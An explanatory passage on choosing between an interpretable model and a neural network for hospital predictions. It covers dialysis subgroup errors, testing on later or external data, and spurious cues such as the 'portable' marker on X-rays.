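The simple model stays within a one-point limit overall, but it would cause about 50 extra errors per 1,000 dialysis patients. The hospital could add an interaction between dialysis and the most important laboratory results. It would then have to test the new model on fresh cases, because it used the old ones to choose the change.

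The comparison may also change on later data. According to Prior Labs, *Beyond IID* (2026) found that the best tabular foundation models did very well on random test splits but fell behind tuned conventional models when the test cases came from a later period or from a group absent from the training data. TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed this gap, and it matches the best alternatives on tables of up to 100,000 rows. The finding shows that a lead on random test cases may not hold for later periods or new groups, but it doesn't show that simple models handle change better, because most of the alternatives were opaque too.

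The hospital should therefore repeat the test on the most recent months, or on patients from another hospital. Suppose that, out of 10,000 later cases, the network alone is right in 280 and the simple model alone is right in 330. The simple model now leads by 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.0 to 1.0, so even a hospital that accepts no loss of accuracy would have reason to switch.

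Such a reversal could happen if the network had relied on something that later changed. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable" on the image, which identifies the type of machine and not the patient's condition. A simple model can depend on the same kind of cue, but a doctor who reads its formula can notice this and remove the cue before the hospital buys new machines.
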